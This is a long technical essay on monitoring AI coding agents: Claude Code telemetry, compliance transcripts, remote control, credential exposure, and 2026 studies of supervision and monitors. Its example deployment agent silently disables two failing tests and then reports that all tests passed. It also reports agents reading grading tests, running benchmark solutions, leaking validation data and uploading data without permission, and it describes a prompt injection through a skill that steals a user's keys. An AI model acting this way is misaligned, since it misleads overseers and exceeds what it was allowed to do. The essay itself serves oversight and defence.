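Claude Code removes the model's extended thinking from the raw requests and replies, however the switches are set. If a company tags events with the code repository's address, Claude Code strips any credentials from that address. It also hides the names of tools and plugins not made by Anthropic unless tool details are on, since a name can reveal which systems a company uses.

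Claude Code's monitoring handles security settings most carefully. A company can have each computer report the policy it applies, so that administrators can find machines with the wrong rules. In these reports, Claude Code sends the names of the settings but replaces most text values with a marker. It can also send a hash of the whole policy, which lets an administrator check that two machines match without reading either policy. Anthropic leaves the hash off by default because someone could recover a short policy by hashing guesses until one matched.

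### One command with a password in it

Suppose Claude Code is the agent deploying version 2.4 of the booking website. It applies the database change with this command:

`mysql --verbose --user=deploy --password=Harbour-42 bookings < change.sql`

The file change.sql contains the instructions for the database, and the `--verbose` option prints them as they run. Each row below keeps the settings of the rows above it.

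| Setting | What the collector receives about this step |
|---|---|
| Telemetry off | Nothing |
| Telemetry on, no content switches | A Bash command succeeded, with its duration and the sizes of its input and output |
| Prompts added | The developer's request to deploy version 2.4, and Claude's reply, which may repeat the password |
| Tool details added | The whole command, including "Harbour-42" |
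| Tool content added, with tracing on | The printed database instructions |
| Raw requests and replies added | The conversation up to this point, sent again with each later request to the model |

When tool details are logged, a password in a command is certain to reach the company's monitoring system. Claude Code can shorten long arguments in one field of the event, but it sends the full command in another. Anthropic warns that arguments may contain sensitive values and tells companies to filter them in their own systems. It adds no masking of secrets at this level, so the password has already left the developer's computer before a filter can remove it.

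If raw request logging is turned on, each logged request can contain another copy of the password, because the model has no memory between requests and Claude Code resends the conversation each time. By default, Claude Code cuts long requests to about 60 kilobytes in the logged event, but it can instead write them to disk in full.

The gap between the second and fourth rows is large, because a supervisor sees either only that some command ran or the entire command. The collector could narrow this gap by keeping the program's name, `mysql`, and deleting the arguments before it passes the event to the dashboard. The dashboard's viewers would know that the agent had used the database, but the collector would still receive the password.

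### Supervising with the default events

A supervisor can learn a good deal about how people are controlling the agent without seeing any content. Claude Code logs an event for every permission decision, with a code for its source. A person may have said yes once or told Claude Code not to ask again. An existing rule or setting may have allowed the command without anyone being asked. The decision may also have come from a hook, a program that Claude Code runs at set points in its work. Another event records each change of permission mode, such as from the default mode to one that bypasses permission checks. A company could raise an alarm on that event without collecting any prompts.

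These events wouldn't reveal the two disabled tests, because the test run would appear as a successful Bash command whether it ran 214 tests or 212.

Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, argues that people should trust observed evidence of an agent's work over its closing statement. The handbook notes that every event raised while Claude Code processes a prompt carries the prompt's identifier, so an investigator can reconstruct all the activity that followed from that prompt. By default, the reconstruction shows the order and timing of the steps and whether each succeeded, but it shows what each shell command did only if the company has turned on tool details.

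Telemetry also has to resist interference from the people and projects it covers. Claude Code ignores export settings stored in a code repository, so a malicious project can't send a developer's prompts to an outsider's collector. Administrators can set the destination through managed settings, which developers cannot override. But a developer can still turn telemetry off unless administrators also set the exporter this way.

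Claude Code also partly protects the collector's token by not passing its telemetry variables to the commands it runs, so a command that prints its environment won't accidentally expose them. In Anthropic's cloud environments, though, anyone who uses an environment can read its variables, and Anthropic advises companies not to put the token there.

### Transcripts through the Compliance API

Compliance staff may need the actual text of a session, for example to answer a legal request or to check whether customer data has left the company. Anthropic's Compliance API gives them transcripts of their organisation's sessions. The API first covered chats. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced that it now also covers coding sessions, in beta, for customers on the Enterprise plan.

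Anthropic captures these sessions on its own servers as requests from Claude Code reach the model, so the developer's computer needs no extra software. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* says a reader gets prompts, responses, tool calls and the text of tool results, but not the model's thinking, the system prompt or images. Long tool inputs and results are cut off at 10,000 bytes each unless the reader requests more, up to about a megabyte each.

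Anthropic states that "nothing masks URLs, credentials, or personal data" in the transcripts. The `mysql` command would therefore appear with its password, even if the company had never turned on any telemetry switches.

Reading transcripts requires a Compliance Access Key with the scope `read:compliance_user_data`. Anthropic doesn't accept the separate keys that administrators use for other tasks, so someone who steals a key for managing accounts can't read conversations with it. The session endpoints are read-only, so a thief with the compliance key couldn't use them to instruct an agent or delete session transcripts.

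But the scope does not limit a reviewer to one developer or one investigation. A request for the list of local sessions returns those of every linked organisation the key can read, and reviewers can filter the list by time but not by user. Anthropic also describes the compliance key as a way to retrieve chats and file content. A company that wants narrower access would have to keep the key inside its own program, which would check each reviewer's request and return only the sessions the case requires.

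### Six years of commands

Anthropic keeps captured transcripts of local sessions for six years by default. An organisation can set its own period, subject to any legal duty to keep logs longer. The maximum is 30 days for organisations set up for American health-privacy rules.

The long default greatly increases what a thief could read. In the earlier example of 12 agents, 90 days of history held 216,000 commands. Six years would hold about 5.3 million commands and, at the same rate of one in 1,000, about 5,300 credentials, though many of the older ones would no longer work. The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026) described the transcript endpoints as new in August 2026, so no company could have six years of history before 2032.

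If a company later shortens the retention period, the API immediately stops returning older activity, so someone with a stolen key loses access to it. But Anthropic stores each message for the period that applied when it captured the message, so an attacker who reached Anthropic's own systems could still find the older text. A company that wants a short history should therefore set the period before it starts collecting.

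### What the transcripts miss

The API leaves out several kinds of Claude Code session altogether:

- sessions that use an API key from Anthropic's developer console instead of an Enterprise login
- sessions that reach the model through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry
- coding sessions that run in the cloud
- sessions under zero data retention, an arrangement in which Anthropic does not keep the content

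A developer who wanted to avoid review could switch to a personal API key, so an empty list doesn't prove that nobody used the agent. A company can reduce this risk by controlling which logins its computers accept.

Even a complete transcript records only the exchange with the model, not everything that happened on the computer. If the deployment agent starts a script that copies 500 files, the transcript includes the command and any text it returned, but not the individual copies unless the script listed them. Local files that Claude Code never sent to the model don't appear either.

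The transcripts still have an advantage over an agent's own log, because neither the agent nor an intruder on the developer's laptop can rewrite the copy on Anthropic's servers. They are close to independent observation of the words that passed between Claude Code and the model, but they are weaker evidence of what commands returned, since the text of each result comes from the laptop. When Claude Code supplies earlier responses as history, Anthropic labels any that don't match what it captured. An investigator should treat these responses with caution because their authorship is unverified.

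In a related criticism, The Hacker News says the transcripts miss local hooks, local configuration, and the activity of models from other companies. A hook can run commands without involving the model, so those commands may never reach Anthropic. Telemetry fills part of this gap, because Claude Code can list the existing hooks at the start of a session and report when they run.

The article's figures come from Token Security, which works in this market, so some caution is warranted. The company commissioned a survey of 418 IT and security professionals, in which 68 per cent rated their visibility into AI agents as high. Yet 82 per cent had discovered an agent in the past year that security, IT or governance staff hadn't known about. The two groups must overlap considerably, which suggests that many companies overestimate how much their monitoring covers.

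### Remote Control from a phone

People mostly read telemetry and transcripts after the work is done. With Remote Control, a developer can follow a session live from a phone or another computer and give it further instructions.

When a developer monitors Claude Code from a phone, it keeps running on the developer's computer, which has to stay on. The files stay on that computer, and commands run there. According to Anthropic, Claude Code opens no port for incoming connections. It makes an outgoing encrypted connection to Anthropic's servers and checks for work, and the servers pass messages between it and the phone. There is therefore no control panel for a search engine such as Shodan to find, unlike in January's OpenClaw exposures.

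While Remote Control is connected, Anthropic stores the session's transcript, including messages, responses and tool activity, so that every device shows the same conversation and can catch up after a lost connection. Organisations with zero data retention can't use the feature.

To use Remote Control, a developer must sign in with a Claude account. Remote Control rejects API keys and the long-lived tokens that people create for automated jobs, so someone who finds one of those in a log can't use it to take over a session. Anthropic uses several short-lived credentials for the connection, each limited to one purpose, so a copied credential would expire soon and open only part of the connection. Someone who took over the account could obtain new ones.

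Anthropic leaves Remote Control off for Team and Enterprise organisations until an owner enables it. A project's settings can turn off automatic connection for that repository but can't turn it on, so a downloaded project can't connect a developer's session without their knowledge.

The session list can disclose information before anyone opens a session. If the developer hasn't named a session, its title may come from the last meaningful message or from the computer's hostname. A title such as "Apply the price rises before Friday's announcement" would reveal the company's plans to a thief who never opened the transcript. Developers can avoid this by giving each session a short, neutral name at the start.

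A disconnection message in Remote Control doesn't show the phone's user whether Claude is still working on the computer. The term "unreachable" in the Agent Status Protocol has the same ambiguity. An interactive session continues during a network outage and reconnects later, so a developer who relies on the phone to stop the agent can't do so until the connection returns.

### A stolen phone or account

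A thief with an unlocked phone signed in to Claude can read the conversation and uncommitted code changes, look up file paths in the project, and send the agent new instructions. As with OpenClaw's panel, the thief can also have the agent fetch files that the screen doesn't show.

Permission prompts offer little protection in this situation. They also appear on connected devices, so the thief can request a command and then approve it. The remaining limits are those the thief can't change from the phone, such as rules that forbid a command outright or a sandbox that keeps the agent away from other files.

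Someone who steals an account can view or steer its sessions from any browser, unless the organisation uses Trusted Devices, an Anthropic feature that is in beta and off by default. With Trusted Devices on, viewing or steering a session requires a device that the user has enrolled and a sign-in less than 18 hours old. The user can renew the sign-in with a fingerprint, face scan or passkey.

Trusted Devices stops an attacker who has stolen only a browser's session token, because the attacker doesn't have the enrolled device. It is less effective against the thief of an unlocked phone, who may have up to 18 hours before the first biometric check because a user who signed in recently sees no prompt. An attacker who can complete a full sign-in, including any second factor, could probably enrol their own device, because new devices can enrol soon after one. Sessions already running when an administrator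 turns the feature on stay unprotected until they end.

After a theft, the owner can remove the phone from the list of trusted devices, which revokes its credential at once. If the owner can't sign in, an administrator can sign them out everywhere. Someone at the computer can also disconnect Remote Control or close Claude Code. Turning off Remote Control for the whole organisation may take longer, because an open session checks the organisation's policy only about once an hour.

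The owner would still need to replace any credentials in the conversation. If the company also used the Compliance API and had turned on tool details, the password "Harbour-42" could be stored in four places: Remote Control's transcript, the compliance transcript, the telemetry collector, and a file on the laptop. Anthropic says Claude Code keeps local transcripts in plain text, by default for 30 days. Claude Code deletes old transcripts only when someone starts it, so an unused laptop can keep them much longer.

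### Approving a command from a phone

Suppose the developer is on a train when the deployment agent needs permission to run the `mysql` command. Claude Code can send a notification that it needs a decision, but the developer has to open the session to see the request.

If the phone showed only "Claude wants to run a command", the password would be protected, but the developer could not responsibly approve the command, which might add a column or delete every booking. Showing the full command allows a better decision but puts the password on a second device, and Remote Control's transcript puts it on Anthropic's servers.

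Much of this conflict comes from the password, which the developer doesn't need. If the database program read it from a protected file, the command would contain only the names of the database and the file with the changes, both of which matter to the decision. Removing secrets from commands before they run is better than masking them on the phone, because it also keeps them out of the telemetry and transcripts.

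Even the complete command doesn't show whether the database change is safe, because the change itself is in change.sql, which the developer also has to read. Remote Control can show changes to files in a code repository, but the developer would be reviewing database instructions on a small screen, perhaps without the table definitions or test results at hand. A phone is good for learning that an agent is waiting but poor for reviewing a database change.

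For this command, it makes sense to wait until the developer is back at a computer. Waiting is fairly safe because Claude Code keeps permission prompts open until someone answers them and never treats silence as consent. The delay leaves the third server without the update for a few more hours, while a mistaken approval could damage every customer's booking. For a command that only reads a log or reruns the tests, the delay would do more harm than good, and approving from the phone is good enough.

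A company that wants to enforce this distinction shouldn't rely on a note in the project's instructions. Soldani separates instructions, which an agent may fail to follow, from permission rules and sandboxes, which the software enforces. In this scheme, managed policy is the only control that a user can't remove. The company could use it to forbid the agent from running commands against the live database, so that nobody could approve one from a phone. A person would then review change.sql and run it by hand.

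A hurried answer at a permission prompt can also have lasting effects, because the developer may be able to choose "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a rule allowing matching commands in future. In an ordinary interactive session, telemetry attributes the first decision to the user but later ones to the configuration. A supervisor who wants to find such rules should look for the first event, because later ones look the same as any other automatic approval.

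Claude Code records an approval in a decision event, but none of the fields specific to that event identifies the device that gave the answer. An investigator would need other evidence to tell the developer's approvals from those of someone who stole the developer's phone. The software that returns a decision can also rewrite the command before it runs. An investigator can see the change only if tool details are on, by comparing the command in the decision event with the one in the result event.

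### The channels compared

The table compares these channels by the five classes of information that a monitoring interface can show. "Full telemetry" means every content switch is on, including tracing.

| Channel | State | Outcomes | Commands | Logs | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default telemetry | Recent activity and permission decisions | Success of each tool call; counts of commits and changed lines | Tool names and sizes only | Lengths, times and costs, without text | None intended |
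| Telemetry with tool details | The same | The same, with full error messages | Complete shell commands | Tool arguments, without prompts or responses | Any in arguments or error messages |
| Full telemetry | The same | Command output and file contents | Complete | The conversation, without the model's thinking | Any in the conversation |
| Compliance API | Time of last activity, but no status for local sessions | Whatever responses and tool results report | Included, with very long ones cut | Six years by default, without thinking or system prompts | Any in the transcript, unmasked |
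| Remote Control | Live, including requests for approval | The conversation and changes to the code | Visible, and the viewer can request new ones | The conversation while connected | Any in the conversation, and any the agent can fetch |

Default telemetry comes closest to least disclosure, but it reports an approval only after someone has given it, so it doesn't show a supervisor that an agent is waiting now. Anthropic's notifications do, but only while Remote Control is active. The phone that receives these harmless messages can therefore also open Remote Control, the channel that discloses the most.

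## Experiments on what supervisors lose when they see less

A company that gives its supervisors only a status feed, or only Claude Code's default telemetry, limits what a thief can take. But it also needs to know how much worse the supervisors will do their job. Several experiments from 2026 measured parts of this loss, some by testing people and others by using AI models as supervisors.

### What agents leave out of their reports

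Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, tested how much a reader can learn from the progress reports a coding agent writes for its user. They used 37 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in open-source Python projects, each with hidden tests that show whether a repair works. The agent investigated each fault, repaired it, tested the repair and assessed the remaining risk. After each stage, the researchers compared its reports with the full record.

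The researchers' definition of "task state" is much broader than the state in a status feed. It includes facts, failures, progress, decisions, risks and details of the environment. An AI model extracted such items from the full record and rated their importance from 1 to 3. The researchers discarded items rated 1, which were trivial details. A 2 meant the item helped explain the agent's progress, and a 3 meant a user who didn't know it might give different instructions or reach a different judgement.

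The model then turned a sample of the items into questions with reference answers. A fresh copy of the model answered each question three times from one view of the work, and a separate judging step compared its answers with the reference. A correct answer scored 1 point, a partly correct answer 0.5, and a wrong answer or "unknown" 0. The researchers kept 4,799 of 4,855 questions, dropping those that could be fully answered from the task description alone and those that even the full record did not help answer.

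| What the reader saw | Average length in characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A structured summary only | 3,015 | 45.2% |
| The user's instructions and all the agent's reports so far | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Everything visible by scrolling back through the terminal | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| The full record without the model's reasoning | Not given | 89.0% |
| The full record | Not given | 92.7% |

Reports alone therefore left a gap of 40.7 points. The agent could have filled most of it, since it answered 93.6 per cent of the questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly, but a supervisor who reads only the reports doesn't know which questions to ask.

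In a task on the web framework Django, the agent discovered that its fix could cause an error on sites with certain custom user accounts. If a user changed their password and then opened the site on another device, the site might return a server error instead of logging them out. The reports never conveyed this, and a supervisor would probably want to know it before a release. In another task, a command undid the agent's changes and then failed before running any tests. The agent restored the changes and tested again, and its reports included only the later results. Most supervisors would not need to know about the failed command.

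To see whether the gap came mostly from such harmless omissions, Xu and colleagues had two AI models judge which of 200 questions mattered for supervision. On the 125 questions that both marked relevant, the reports scored 55.3 per cent and the full record 91.4 per cent, a gap nearly as large as before. Even in the 30 tasks where the repair passed the hidden tests, the final gap was 34.8 points, although the user's last instruction had been to assess the remaining risk.

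The gap recurred with Claude Code and two other agent programs, ranging from 39 to 49 points on 12 tasks. When a model from another company, DeepSeek, wrote, answered and graded new questions about the original 37 runs, the gap was 39.8 points.

All the readers were models, so the scores don't measure what people would notice. Questions drawn from a detailed record may also favour exact names and numbers that a supervisor could do without. However, a gap of 36.9 points remained on 74 questions that two models agreed did not depend on such details. The 37 tasks were easier than the wider set of 76 they came from, and the gap across all 76 was slightly larger, at 43.8 points.

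### Mentioned but not explained

Two people examined 195 of the items readers had failed to recover from the reports. After weighting the sample, one attributed 55 per cent of the gap to items the reports mentioned without enough detail and 42 per cent to items they never mentioned. The other's figures were 59 and 34 per cent. One Django report, for example, mentioned that the agent had used "a fake psql" (a stand-in for a database program) in its tests, but not that the agent had written two scripts for this purpose or what each one did.

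Adding a bare mention of a missing item to a report made no detectable difference to the score. Adding the evidence behind it raised the score by 18.9 points compared with the mention alone. An agent working by itself would probably achieve a smaller gain, because the researchers chose the evidence while looking at the reference answers. The difference is still relevant to the agent that switched off two failing tests before deploying the booking website. Its report could mention the change as "adjusted the test suite", but a supervisor would need something like "two tests failed, so I switched them off" to act on it.

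When a model rewrote the reports from the full record at about the same total length, scores rose by roughly eight points. Telling the model to focus on the kinds of information that reports usually omit gave no detectable further benefit. A company could therefore give supervisors more informative reports of about the same length, but the program that writes them needs access to the full record.

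A targeted summary helped much more when it was longer. Xu and colleagues added summaries to the original reports and measured recovery of facts that a reader could not infer. An ordinary summary of about 1,600 characters raised recovery from 1.7 to 3.1 per cent, while a targeted one of about 5,700 characters raised it to 60.2 per cent.

The researchers also tested whether missing facts would change a supervisor's behaviour, again with a model as the supervisor. The model changed its next instruction more often when it received a fact missing from the reports than when it received one it already had, a difference of 18.9 points. There was less evidence that the new instruction addressed that fact.

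### What more raw text adds

Reading back through the terminal improved recovery by 21.5 points over the reports, but it took almost four times as much text and still left a gap of 19.1 points, partly because terminals often collapse or cut off long output. A record with the complete tool calls and results, but without the model's reasoning, closed 15.4 points of that gap, and adding the reasoning closed the remaining 3.7.

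Claude Code's telemetry and Anthropic's compliance transcripts both omit the model's thinking, and judging by these figures, a supervisor loses little without it. Withholding command results hurts supervision much more, although those results are also a common source of leaked credentials.

The score of 73.6 per cent is probably too optimistic for a busy person with a terminal, because people skim text that a model would read in full. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents that write 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an average adult reads about five. Someone who watches three such agents could keep up with only a small part of their output.

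### Two dashboards tested on people

A better layout can help supervisors without disclosing more. The user study in *AgentGUI* compared the AgentGUI interface with the existing dashboard of Hermes, the agent AgentGUI was mainly built for. Eight participants each examined two recorded runs, one in each interface, and answered 14 or 15 questions per run about what the agent had done, how it had spent its time and which files it had produced. The runs involved training an image classifier and improving a prompt for medical questions.

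Participants took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the Hermes dashboard. They answered 93 per cent of the questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80 per cent with Hermes, though one score of 50 per cent pulled down the Hermes average. They also reported less effort and frustration with AgentGUI. Both interfaces offered the same categories of information, and the quiz questions indicated where to look. The study therefore supports separating reasoning, tool calls and files on the screen, but it didn't test what happens when an interface leaves one of them out.

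Long and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested live supervision with ParallelPilot, a tool that helps a developer divide work among several coding agents. It logs each session and shows on one dashboard which agents have finished, failed, become stuck or asked a question. Sixteen participants from Microsoft each worked on two small software projects, one with ParallelPilot and one with their usual kind of coding tools. They had 20 minutes per project to complete six tickets, each describing a feature to add or a problem to fix.

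| Measure | Usual tools | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Effort of keeping track of agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting an agent (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

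Participants completed 63 per cent more tickets per minute and found it much easier to notice when an agent needed them. The last two rows show no statistically significant change. When Long and colleagues asked which setup made the agents' output easier to check, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose their usual tools.

Some participants felt they understood the work less well with the dashboard. Two said that switching between terminals in their usual routine refreshed their memory, because they had to reconstruct what each agent was doing. Another said they were "less likely to ask follow-up questions in the terminal and deeply inspect". Long and colleagues recommend a short path from each summary back to the code and the evidence. Like the evidence links on Nguyen and colleagues' list, that path needs its own permission check.

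The experiment cannot show whether participants accepted faulty code, because neither setup required them to review the code. The researchers did check that reported tickets matched real changes. ParallelPilot added a summary but kept the terminals, so the gains don't show that a summary alone is enough. The gains do suggest that knowing which agent needs attention is valuable, and the Agent Status Protocol's task states could supply much of that information. The dashboard did not measurably help participants with the separate task of judging the agents' work.

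### Evidence selected for a decision

Another program can read the full record and show the supervisor only the decisions that need checking, with the evidence for each. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested this with AI models as monitors. Their benchmark has three sets of 100 examples:

- **Missing requirements:** the researchers removed several conditions from a task description, and the monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the description no longer covers.
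- **Silent changes:** the researchers altered five behaviours in a program so that it no longer matched its description but still passed its existing tests.
- **Real sessions:** the monitor reads a recorded session up to the point just before the user objected to something, and has to identify the decision that the user should have checked.

The Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph method first divides the record into pieces of evidence and keeps a reference to the source of each. It then groups pieces that belong to the same activity. In a session record, a group contains the user's request, the agent's actions and the agent's reply. The method combines related groups into larger units, with links between them where the record shows a connection. All of these steps follow fixed rules and use no language model. The monitor, which is a language model, then reads the organised evidence and decides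 what the user should check.

For the booking website, one group might contain the instruction to deploy version 2.4 if the tests passed, the command that switched off two tests, and the agent's statement that all the tests had passed. These items could be thousands of lines apart in the log, but the problem is easy to see when they are side by side.

Sun and colleagues ran eight models on the original records and on the same material organised as a graph. In the real sessions, the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34 to 55 per cent of cases with the original record and in 37 to 61 per cent with the graph, and every model improved. For three of the models, the average rate of correct citations with the original record fell from 66.7 per cent in the shortest third of sessions to 42.2 per cent in the longest third, where the graph raised it by 10.8 points.

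With the graph, one model found correct evidence in more of the real sessions but described the decision slightly less accurately. Even in the best results, the monitor missed many decisions, so a supervisor who saw only its findings would miss them too.

The researchers also measured unnecessary alerts. From each set, they took 50 examples with a decision worth disclosing to the user and added 50 without one. The table shows the percentage of examples that each of three monitors flagged, first with the original material and then with the graph.

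| Monitor | Examples | Decisions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Missing requirements | 64 → 76 | 28 → 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Silent changes | 84 → 86 | 52 → 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Real sessions | 90 → 94 | 88 → 84 |
| Kimi K3 | Missing requirements | 76 → 84 | 22 → 20 |
| Kimi K3 | Silent changes | 86 → 88 | 38 → 22 |
| Kimi K3 | Real sessions | 50 → 58 | 40 → 30 |
| GLM-5.3 | Missing requirements | 70 → 80 | 24 → 16 |
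| GLM-5.3 | Silent changes | 72 → 76 | 24 → 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | Real sessions | 46 → 54 | 36 → 16 |

Detection improved in all nine comparisons, and false alarms fell in eight. But GPT-5.6 Luna still raised an alert in 84 per cent of the real sessions that needed none, so its detection rate of 94 per cent is little evidence that it can tell which sessions need an alert.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where far fewer than half of all sessions contain a decision worth checking. Suppose 50 sessions in 1,000 do. At the rates in the table, GLM-5.3 with the graph would correctly flag 27 of them and wrongly flag 152 others, so about one alert in seven would be right. GPT-5.6 Luna would flag 47 of the 50, along with 798 others, so a supervisor would do almost as well by checking every session.

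People also ignore correct warnings. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers, in which 94 per cent failed to notice sabotage by a coding agent. When a monitor explicitly warned them, 56 per cent still accepted the malicious code.

Sun and colleagues also built the method into OpenAI's coding agent Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one, Codex had added examples derived from the validation data to the training data, which made the results look better than they were. In another, the checks of an online service had passed only because they reused saved responses. Codex told the user about the main problem in all five cases with the review and in none without it. These demonstrations were chosen to suit the method, so they don't show how often it would work.

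The automated "manager" in *AgentGUI* also selects evidence, but starts from the task, which it breaks into criteria. It looks for evidence of each criterion in the agent's record and files, and sends the agent back to work if something is missing. In the test, small models had to produce 15 files from a synthetic patient's records, in 50 runs each. One audit raised the completion rate from 44 to 78 per cent for one model and from 92 to 98 per cent for the largest. The scoring program checked only that the files existed, so it would have accepted files with wrong contents.

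Selected evidence may help a supervisor more than either a brief report or the raw record. Xu and colleagues found that evidence helped where a mention did not, and Sun and colleagues found that monitors usually did better with organised evidence than with the original material. But no experiment has yet compared all three with human supervisors making the same decisions.

Selection also means that someone who steals a supervisor's session gets only the flagged decisions and their evidence, provided that the references back to the source don't open the rest of the record. An attacker who controls the monitoring server still gets as much as they would without selection, because the program that organises the evidence has to read everything. Excerpts can still contain passwords, so they need redaction before the supervisor sees them.

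### A record the agent does not write

Selected evidence is only as reliable as the record it comes from. Bühler and three colleagues built AgentSpy to record what an agent does without relying on the agent's own log. The agent runs in a small virtual machine, where AgentSpy records system calls (requests that programs make to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program). It also records network traffic. The record covers every program the agent starts, directly or through a script.

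In the paper's illustration, an attacker has added an instruction to a citation-checking skill that tells the agent to refresh a cache by running a script before reporting its results. The script uploads the user's private login keys to an outside server and then performs the expected check. The agent's log contains only one command, which finished successfully, but AgentSpy's record shows the upload program opening a key file and connecting to the server.

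The researchers tested AgentSpy on five kinds of attack from an existing benchmark, running each five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction. AgentSpy detected 14 of these attacks, including every theft of data, destruction of files, denial of service and installation of malware. It raised no false alarms in the other 32 runs.

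AgentSpy missed all four backdoors. In those runs, the script added an attacker's address to the places where the project could send its code, but the agent never sent any. The change affected a file in the agent's own workspace, where the rules allow writing. The rules would probably also miss the two disabled tests, because editing a project's files is normal work for a coding agent. AgentSpy can show that the agent changed a file, but someone still has to judge whether the change was appropriate.

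Bühler and colleagues also looked for unwanted behaviour in work that had succeeded. They ran 77 tasks three times with each of three models, and in 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed the tests. Two of the researchers inspected the records of these runs and found behaviour that a supervisor who saw only the test results would have missed. In 16 of the 88 combinations (18 per cent), the agent did something unrelated to the task, most often contacting an irrelevant online service. In six cases, the agent read the tests that would grade its work, and in two, it ran the benchmark's own solution instead of working out the answer.

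The recording did not noticeably slow the agents, although ten runs per condition were only enough to detect a large slowdown. AgentSpy analyses its record after the run, so a supervisor would learn of a stolen key too late to prevent the theft.

The record is also a new target for attackers. It contains every command with its arguments, so it would include the password "Harbour-42" from the `mysql` command. It can also contain secrets that the agent's own log lacks, for example when a script passes a password to another program without printing it. Its file paths and server addresses can be sensitive too. The researchers measured how well AgentSpy detects problems and how fast it runs, but not how much an attacker could learn from its record.

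A supervisor does not need the full raw record. AgentSpy condenses each run into a diagram of the programs used, the files opened and the servers contacted, with a count for each. A company could keep the raw record on a separate system and show supervisors only the diagram and a short description of any alert. It would need to trim the alerts, because AgentSpy includes the full command line of the program that broke the rule. It might also need to mask file paths in the diagram.

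### Filtering a screen before a remote agent sees it

The most precise figures on withholding information come from *MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents rather than human supervisors. Some agents operate ordinary applications by sending a description of the whole screen to a model on a remote server. If the task is to answer an email, the description may include a login code visible in a notification. *MINIM* uses a trusted program on the user's device to filter the description before it leaves.

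The program scores every element on the screen from 0 to 10 for how sensitive it is and how necessary it is to the task. It removes elements with a necessity score below 1. If a remaining element has a sensitivity score of 5 or more, the program replaces the sensitive text with a placeholder, so that a password field, for example, is still visible to the agent. It leaves everything else unchanged.

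Yu and colleagues tested it on 662 combinations of screen and task from shopping, Reddit and Gmail pages to which they had added invented secrets. They measured leakage as the amount of sensitive text that the remote agent received but did not need, weighted by sensitivity. In the table, "Full screen" means no filtering. The two single-score filters keep a fixed 20 per cent of the elements.

| Filter | Leakage, compared with the full screen | Task-critical elements kept | Task-critical buttons and input fields kept |
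|---|---|---|---|
| Full screen | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeps the least sensitive elements | 38.0% | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| Keeps the most necessary elements | 20.3% | 94.5% | 97.3% |
| MINIM | 10.1% | 94.9% | 99.3% |
| MINIM, removing elements instead of masking them | 9.9% | 90.5% | 96.5% |

MINIM cut leakage by about 90 per cent, while the agent lost 5.1 per cent of the elements it needed and 0.7 per cent of the necessary buttons and input fields. The two loss figures are only a proxy for task success, because they measure whether the necessary parts of the screen survived, not whether an agent completed the task. A single missing element could make a task impossible, so the loss in completed tasks could be larger or smaller than 5 per cent.

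The second row shows a risk in designing monitoring interfaces. A filter that considers only sensitivity removes nearly everything that matters to the task and still leaks more than MINIM does. *CAPED* (2026), a similar filter for agents that operate phones, also takes the task and the screen into account, because hiding everything sensitive would remove what the agent needs to act.

Yu and colleagues count only unnecessary information as leakage. When they showed every element that MINIM would normally mask, leakage rose only from 10.10 to 10.14 per cent, because the task required those elements. A thief with a stolen session can use a password whether or not the task required it, so a company estimating what the thief gains would have to count necessary secrets as well.

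Supervisors also need to see different things than agents do. A program can learn from examples that an agent answering an email needs the email, but a supervisor has to notice things that aren't part of the task. Bühler and colleagues describe a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent already had the right data but uploaded it to a public website without permission, just to get a link it could cite. A filter that kept only what the task required might hide the upload from the supervisor. Yu and colleagues list hiding information from oversight as a possible misuse of their method.

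A filter for supervisors would therefore have to score information by whether it is needed for the supervisor's decision rather than for the agent's task. It would have to keep the few facts needed to approve the database change, along with any action the agent took outside its instructions.

### Supervision and exposure in one experiment

None of these six studies measured both how well someone can supervise from a session and how much a thief could gain from it. The tests of agents' reports, AgentGUI, ParallelPilot, the behaviour graph and AgentSpy did not measure exposure. MINIM measured a form of exposure, but not supervision. The experiment on customers' records in *Where the Evidence Lives* came closer, because it measured which faults could be diagnosed and which identities could be recovered from an exported trace. But programs made the diagnoses, and the exports were not a stolen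 session with months of history.

A company could run a small version of the missing experiment on perhaps 40 of its own past deployments. It would put a known fault into half of them and prepare each deployment in four forms: a status line, an agent's report, a full log and a selection of evidence. Supervisors would accept or reject the deployments, each seeing a given deployment in only one form. The company would count the faults the supervisors missed and the sound deployments they rejected. It would then give a security tester a session for each form of the interface, including its normal history, and count the credentials the tester finds that still work and the systems they open.

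## Separate views for separate roles, and the duty to keep logs

People other than an agent's supervisor may also need to know what it did. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that users, developers, auditors and people affected by an agent's action need different evidence about it. A full record would show most of them far more than they need, while a short summary could leave out what someone needs to dispute a decision. The paper therefore proposes keeping one underlying record and deriving a separate view for each role.

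### Five views of one action

Suppose the two tests that the deployment agent switched off had checked how the booking website handles dates. Version 2.4 goes live, the database change runs, and some customers' bookings move by a day. The table applies the paper's roles to this case.

| Role | What the view contains | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| User who gave the agent the task | The steps with real consequences, the current state, and what can still be changed | Version 2.4 is live, the agent changed the bookings table, and a backup of the old dates exists |
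| Developer | The detailed sequence of steps, with errors | Two tests failed, and the next command switched them off |
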